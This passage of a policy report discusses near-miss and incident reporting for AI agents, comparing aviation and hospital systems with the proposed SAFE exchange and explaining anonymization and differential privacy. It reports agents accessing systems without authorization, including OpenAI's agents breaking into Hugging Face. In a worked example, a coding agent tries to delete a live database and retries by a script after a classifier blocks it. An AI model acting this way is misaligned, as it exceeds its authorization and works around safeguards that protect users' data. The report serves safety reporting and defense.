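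The act makes these reports and the analysis of them privileged. A patient who sues the hospital generally can't obtain them or use them as evidence. In a criminal case, a judge can release them after a private review, but only if they contain important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

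The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other original records. A patient can still find out which drug a nurse gave and when, but not what the hospital wrote to the safety organization about why the mistake happened. Reports that another law requires may not be covered either. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the federal privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to create, even if the hospital had also placed them in its patient safety system.

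For AI agents, a similar law could protect a company's account of a near miss while leaving the tool calls and system logs available to courts. But people harmed later could no longer use the company's own analysis to show that it knew of the danger. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on that kind of evidence.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most developed proposal for sharing agent near misses between companies is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, then a week-old group of technology companies and other organizations, opened a draft for public comment on August 4, 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

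Members would report an incident if an AI system accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorization, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the probing was unauthorized. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* says they would also report "certain near misses". On a natural reading, these are attempts at one of the listed acts that were stopped in time. The wholesaler's cancelled email would then probably qualify, because it would have exposed confidential discounts. An agent's blocked attempt to delete its own company's database might not, because it didn't threaten an outsider's system or any confidential information.

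Without the limit on near misses, reviewers would have too many reports to read. The vendor in the January example confirmed 500 near misses in one month, which would mean more than 20 reports every working day.

The reporting criteria would not depend on the agent's motive or on whether it believed its target was simulated. Members would therefore have to report an event like Anthropic's test model submitting real visa forms if it met the criteria.

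According to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a member would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, including the prompts, the agent's trace, its tool calls, identity and permissions, and any human approvals. TinyFish, which builds AI agents for the web, warns that events without this evidence could become invisible to the institutions involved. This could happen to many near misses because some products leave the command out of their logs by default.

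The draft sets a series of deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers if there is a credible chance that their data was exposed |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary report of the facts, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on the repairs |

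The draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes the public report subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". Those exceptions are broad enough that a company expecting a lawsuit could probably delay publication. A company that publishes its own report also can't remain anonymous, because readers will know whose agent was involved. In ASRS, by contrast, NASA publishes the lessons.

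Four business days may also be too short to decide whether a blocked action was a near miss. If the reviewers need to ask the user or inspect a backup, the company would have to mark the first report "undetermined" and correct it later. A blocked action may not have affected anyone outside the company, so the confidential report matters more for near misses than the two earlier notices do.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across its members and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the proposal, says its recommendations could include reusable tests, detection rules and policies that software can apply automatically. No single company or industry segment would control the findings, and government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers".

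In early September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so the working group could change the deadlines and duties above. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined when the alliance announced the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Without them, SAFE would depend on deployers and other companies for reports about some of the most widely used agents.

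### How far the aviation comparison holds

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine industries along seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the two established US systems and the SAFE draft.

| Dimension | ASRS | Patient safety organizations | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Correct weaknesses in aviation | Reduce errors in health care | Turn recurring failures into shared safeguards |
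| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone, to NASA | Hospitals and other providers, to a listed organization | Members, to the exchange |
| Type of incident | Aviation safety | Patient care | Security incidents involving AI agents |
| How close to harm | Hazards and near misses, with accidents referred elsewhere | Harm, near misses and unsafe conditions | Incidents and certain near misses |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary | Voluntary | Expected of members, who join by choice |
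| Anonymity | NASA removes names and returns the strip | The organization may know the hospital but must keep it confidential | A principle without a finished procedure |
| What happens afterwards | Alerts, studies and a public database | Analysis and advice | Notices, recommendations and public reports |

The largest difference is legal protection. Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbor for companies that disclose damaging details. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A plaintiff could therefore demand the evidence that a member preserved for the exchange.

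Only legislatures and regulators can offer protection comparable to that of ASRS. The FAA can waive a fine because it imposes the fine, but the alliance has no power over a state attorney general or a customer's lawyer. Contracts could still help with lawsuits between members, for example if members agreed not to use one another's reports as evidence.

A member's extra risk from reporting to SAFE depends on the event. After a serious breach, a company usually has to preserve its records anyway because it can expect a lawsuit. But if an action was blocked and no outsider knows about it, reporting it to SAFE creates a document that might not otherwise exist. A company that investigates under a lawyer's direction may also lose the privilege if it shares the lawyer's findings with outsiders. SAFE's lack of protection is therefore likely to discourage reports of near misses more than reports of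 major incidents.

The alliance is relying on cybersecurity teams' existing practice of exchanging information about attacks. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But Nvidia helped write the draft, and firms that objected could stay out. Near-miss reports also differ from warnings about hackers, because they describe a fault in a company's own agent or in how it used one, while a warning usually describes what someone else did to the company.

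The recipient of SAFE's reports would be less independent than NASA. The Linux Foundation promises neutral governance, but TinyFish notes that reports would go to the alliance itself, whose members include competing companies and vendors of agent security. A separate custodian with its own staff could receive the reports, ask questions and pass on only anonymized records, as NASA does.

Anonymity is also harder to achieve for AI companies than for pilots. Many thousands of pilots could have misheard a controller on a given day, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A report that an unreleased model escaped a cybersecurity test could identify the developer even with all names removed.

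Justin Boitano, another Nvidia executive, compares an agent's harness, the software around the model, to a flight recorder. The comparison fits in that the harness records the agent's actions automatically, but ASRS relies mainly on people's written accounts of what they saw and did. A closer parallel is flight data monitoring, in which airlines analyze recorded data from ordinary flights. According to the reference article on ASRS, many such programs encourage crews to explain an event in writing when the data triggers an alert. An agent product could likewise ask the user for a sentence of explanation after a block.

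### Who should receive reports, and who should have to file them

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*) that existing vulnerability reports don't solve the problem, because there may be no patch to issue when a model uses access it should not have had. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because an agent's failed attempts to cross a boundary rarely become public. Researchers and policy groups broadly agree that more sharing is needed but disagree about who should control it.

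Companies could report to a government agency with power over them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers notify an agency of incidents and that the agency help change their security and safety procedures. GovAI's proposal to make near-miss reporting mandatory would also rely on governments. Such an agency could make a developer fix a problem, but companies would be reporting to an authority that could punish them, an arrangement the FAA gave up in 1975.

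Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, want reporting that is independent of the companies and covers openly released models. An industry exchange covers only its members, and people can run an open-weight model without joining one. SAFE would apply to both open and proprietary systems, but only if a member was involved. A hobbyist or a small deployer would need a channel that accepts reports from anyone, as ASRS does.

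Ezell and colleagues focus more on what investigators need than on who receives the information. They want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used, and to give investigators these records and access to the system on request. Hardly any company could share all of this with competitors. The conflict between investigators' needs and confidentiality is smaller if the company keeps the full evidence, an independent investigator can inspect it, and other companies receive only the anonymized findings.

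Mandatory reporting works best for events that leave evidence outside the company. If an agent takes a hospital's website offline, a regulator can check whether the company reported it, but if a classifier blocks the command first, the company may be the only party that knows. A strict duty to report every near miss could also discourage companies from looking for them, since a company that doesn't review blocked actions will find no near misses to report.

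Voluntary reporting avoids that incentive but lets companies choose flattering examples. Confidentiality at least stops customers and journalists from comparing totals, which could make careful companies that record more near misses look worse than careless ones.

Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. A report to the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does not replace any report the law requires. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a system for AI that combines mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

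For agents, the duty could cover accidents and the few near misses in which every safeguard failed and only luck or a late reversal prevented serious harm. Reports of other near misses could remain voluntary and receive legal protection. Such a law should state that the protection applies even when another law requires companies to keep the same records. Otherwise, courts might reach the same result as in Florida, and a duty to keep logs of near misses would weaken the protection for sharing them.

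Deciding who can read the records is a separate problem. Making them public would let researchers test companies' conclusions and small deployers learn from the records, but attackers could search them for commands that got past a safeguard. Limiting access to members could repeat United's mistake on a larger scale. The CircleID author argues that SAFE will succeed only if its confidential reports lead to public lessons.

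A custodian can reconcile most of these needs by giving different groups different amounts of detail. It could inspect the full trace, send members the anonymized record, and publish the cause, the fix and broad totals after any repairs are complete.

### Anonymizing an agent's trace

Suppose a company makes booking software for dentists. An engineer asks its coding agent to "clear out the old test data before Thursday's demo". The agent finds a settings file with "test" in its name and uses the database address and password in it, but someone has put the live database's address in that file by mistake. The agent issues a command to delete 41,300 appointments from the live database, which was last backed up 11 hours earlier. A classifier blocks the command. The agent tries again 22 seconds later with a script, and the classifier blocks that too. The agent then asks the engineer what to do,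 and she tells it to stop.

This is one near-miss episode with two blocks. Before sharing it, the company should have a reviewer with the full trace settle the label and write down the cause. It should also answer any questions from the custodian before removing details, since the answers could be impossible to find afterward.

The company then removes passwords, access keys and login tokens from a copy of the trace. It should search every request in the trace, because the same secret may appear in many of them. A scanner can find many secrets by their format, but it may miss an ordinary word used as a password. The company should also change every password and key that appeared in the trace, so that any it overlooks no longer work.

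Names are harder to remove because they appear in file paths, email signatures, database names and code comments as well as in the conversation. The company can replace the engineer's name with "Person A" throughout the record, so that readers can still tell who did what. It should assign new labels for each record, because if "Person A" always meant the same engineer, readers could combine details from several records to identify her.

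An unusual function or table can identify the product even after names are removed from the code. The company should replace the command with a description such as "bulk deletion of database rows by date". It should also replace the dental appointments with "live customer data" and the exact number of rows with a range, such as 10,000 to 100,000. The user's instruction can become "delete old test data, with no database named", which preserves the ambiguity that contributed to the mistake.

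Exact times can identify an event if a journalist or customer already knows when a service had trouble. The company can replace the date with the quarter but keep the order of events and the approximate gaps between them. For example, "second attempt within a minute" still shows that the agent tried another route almost immediately.

The remaining details can together identify a company even if each is common. There may be many small software companies and many blocked deletions, but only one small software company whose agent tried to delete health data that quarter. A rule called *k*-anonymity requires every combination of identifying details to match at least *k* records. If *k* is 5 and only two records match, the custodian can broaden "health data" to "customer data" or withhold the field. The custodian should also count the companies behind the matching records, because five records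 from one company don't hide that company.

A table's total can reveal a number the custodian has hidden. If a table shows a total of 60 blocked deletions, lists health care as "fewer than five", and gives numbers for the other industries that add up to 57, a reader can subtract and get 3 for health care. To prevent this, the custodian has to hide another industry's number or leave out the total.

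Before release, people who did not prepare the records should try to identify the companies in them, using news reports, status pages, public code and whatever else they can find, including by searching with a language model. In an exchange with 120 members, random guesses would be right about once in every 120 records. Chance would produce three or more correct answers in 50 records less than 1% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence that the records still reveal too much. The testers should include someone from a competing company, who may recognize details that a general researcher would miss.

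### What readers lose

The most useful detail in the example is that a file labelled "test" contained the live database's address. If the company had reported only "blocked database deletion", other companies would not know what to check. The written cause preserves this detail, but readers have to trust the person who wrote it. That person may have blamed the settings file and left out that the agent also ignored a clear warning from the database.

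An independent custodian could check some of the summaries against the full traces. If it checked 50 and found that 10 gave the wrong cause or left out an important one, readers would know to treat the rest with caution.

Removing the exact model and product versions also makes a report less useful, because other users of the same version may face the same danger. But there are so few major vendors that naming the version reveals one party to the event. The custodian could withhold the version from members and give it confidentially to the vendor, which could then compare the event with others its customers had reported.

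Other companies also can't replay an anonymized record to see whether their safeguards would have blocked the action. The custodian could build an artificial version of the incident for them, with an invented database and a misleading settings file. If agents make the same mistake in this version, it can serve as a reusable test of the kind the Linux Foundation envisions. If they don't, the reconstruction may lack something that mattered in the original.

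### Adding statistical noise

An exchange may also want to publish counts without revealing how many near misses a particular company contributed. Differential privacy adds random noise to the published number, which limits how much anyone can learn from it about whether one company's records were included.

The strength of the protection depends on a parameter called ε (epsilon). Adding or removing all of one company's records can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

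The noise also has to be large enough to hide the biggest contribution that any company can make. Suppose the exchange counts at most 50 events from each company and uses Laplace noise, a common choice in which small errors are likelier than large ones. The scale of the noise is the maximum contribution divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times that scale:

√2 × 50 ÷ 1 ≈ 71

The effect depends on the size of the true count.

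| True count | Standard deviation of the noise, as a share of the count | Range that contains 95% of published values |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 354% | −130 to 170 |
| 500 | 14% | 350 to 650 |
| 5,000 | 1.4% | 4,850 to 5,150 |

Noise of this size hardly changes a count of 5,000, but it makes a count of 20 useless, with a one-in-three chance that the published figure would be below zero. Counts of rare and serious events, such as agents nearly destroying production data, are likely to be this small.

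The exchange could reduce the noise by counting at most 5 events from each company, which would lower the standard deviation to about 7 but discard most of the events from its largest contributors. It could also protect single events instead of whole companies, which would require a standard deviation of only 1.4. However, that would not hide the fact that one company had contributed 15 of the 20 events.

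Publishing counts more often makes the problem worse. If the exchange published a count every month and kept the total ε for the year at 1, it could use only one-twelfth of that each month, and the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 850. An annual count is therefore much more practical. For rare events, the exchange may do better to publish a few carefully anonymized records and no exact total. Adding noise to the counts would not protect those records, because a written account can still reveal which company it came from.

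### A sample shared record

This record describes the blocked deletion at the dental-software company. The company does not share the middle column, except for anything the custodian needs to inspect.

| Field | Company's own record | Shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | Near miss, with two blocks | Near miss, one episode |
| Time | October 13, 2026, 2:03 p.m. | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Organization | Maker of booking software for dentists | Small software company |
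| Agent | Exact product, model and classifier versions | Coding agent, with versions available to the vendor through the custodian |
| Instruction | "Clear out the old test data before Thursday's demo" | Delete old test data, with no database named |
| Proposed action | Command to delete 41,300 appointments | Bulk deletion of 10,000 to 100,000 database rows |
| Target | Live appointments at dental clinics | Live customer data |
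| Authorization | The engineer meant a different database | Outside the user's request, as the user confirmed |
| Attacker involved | No | No |
| What stopped it | Classifier, with the rule's exact name | Classifier, under a rule on destructive actions |
| Next step | Script after 22 seconds, also blocked, then a question to the engineer | One retry by another route within a minute, also blocked, then a question to the user |
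| Likely harm | Clinics unable to see their appointments | Serious disruption for several customers |
| Reversibility | Backup 11 hours old | Partial, from a backup less than a day old |
| Cause | Test settings file with the live database's address and password | A settings file labelled as test gave the agent access to live data |
| Remedy | New password and a separate account for test work | Separate accounts for test and live data |
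| Evidence | Full trace and the engineer's statement | Full trace, which two reviewers examined |

Another company could use this record without knowing where it came from. It could search its own test settings for live addresses and make sure the accounts its agents use for testing can't delete customer data.
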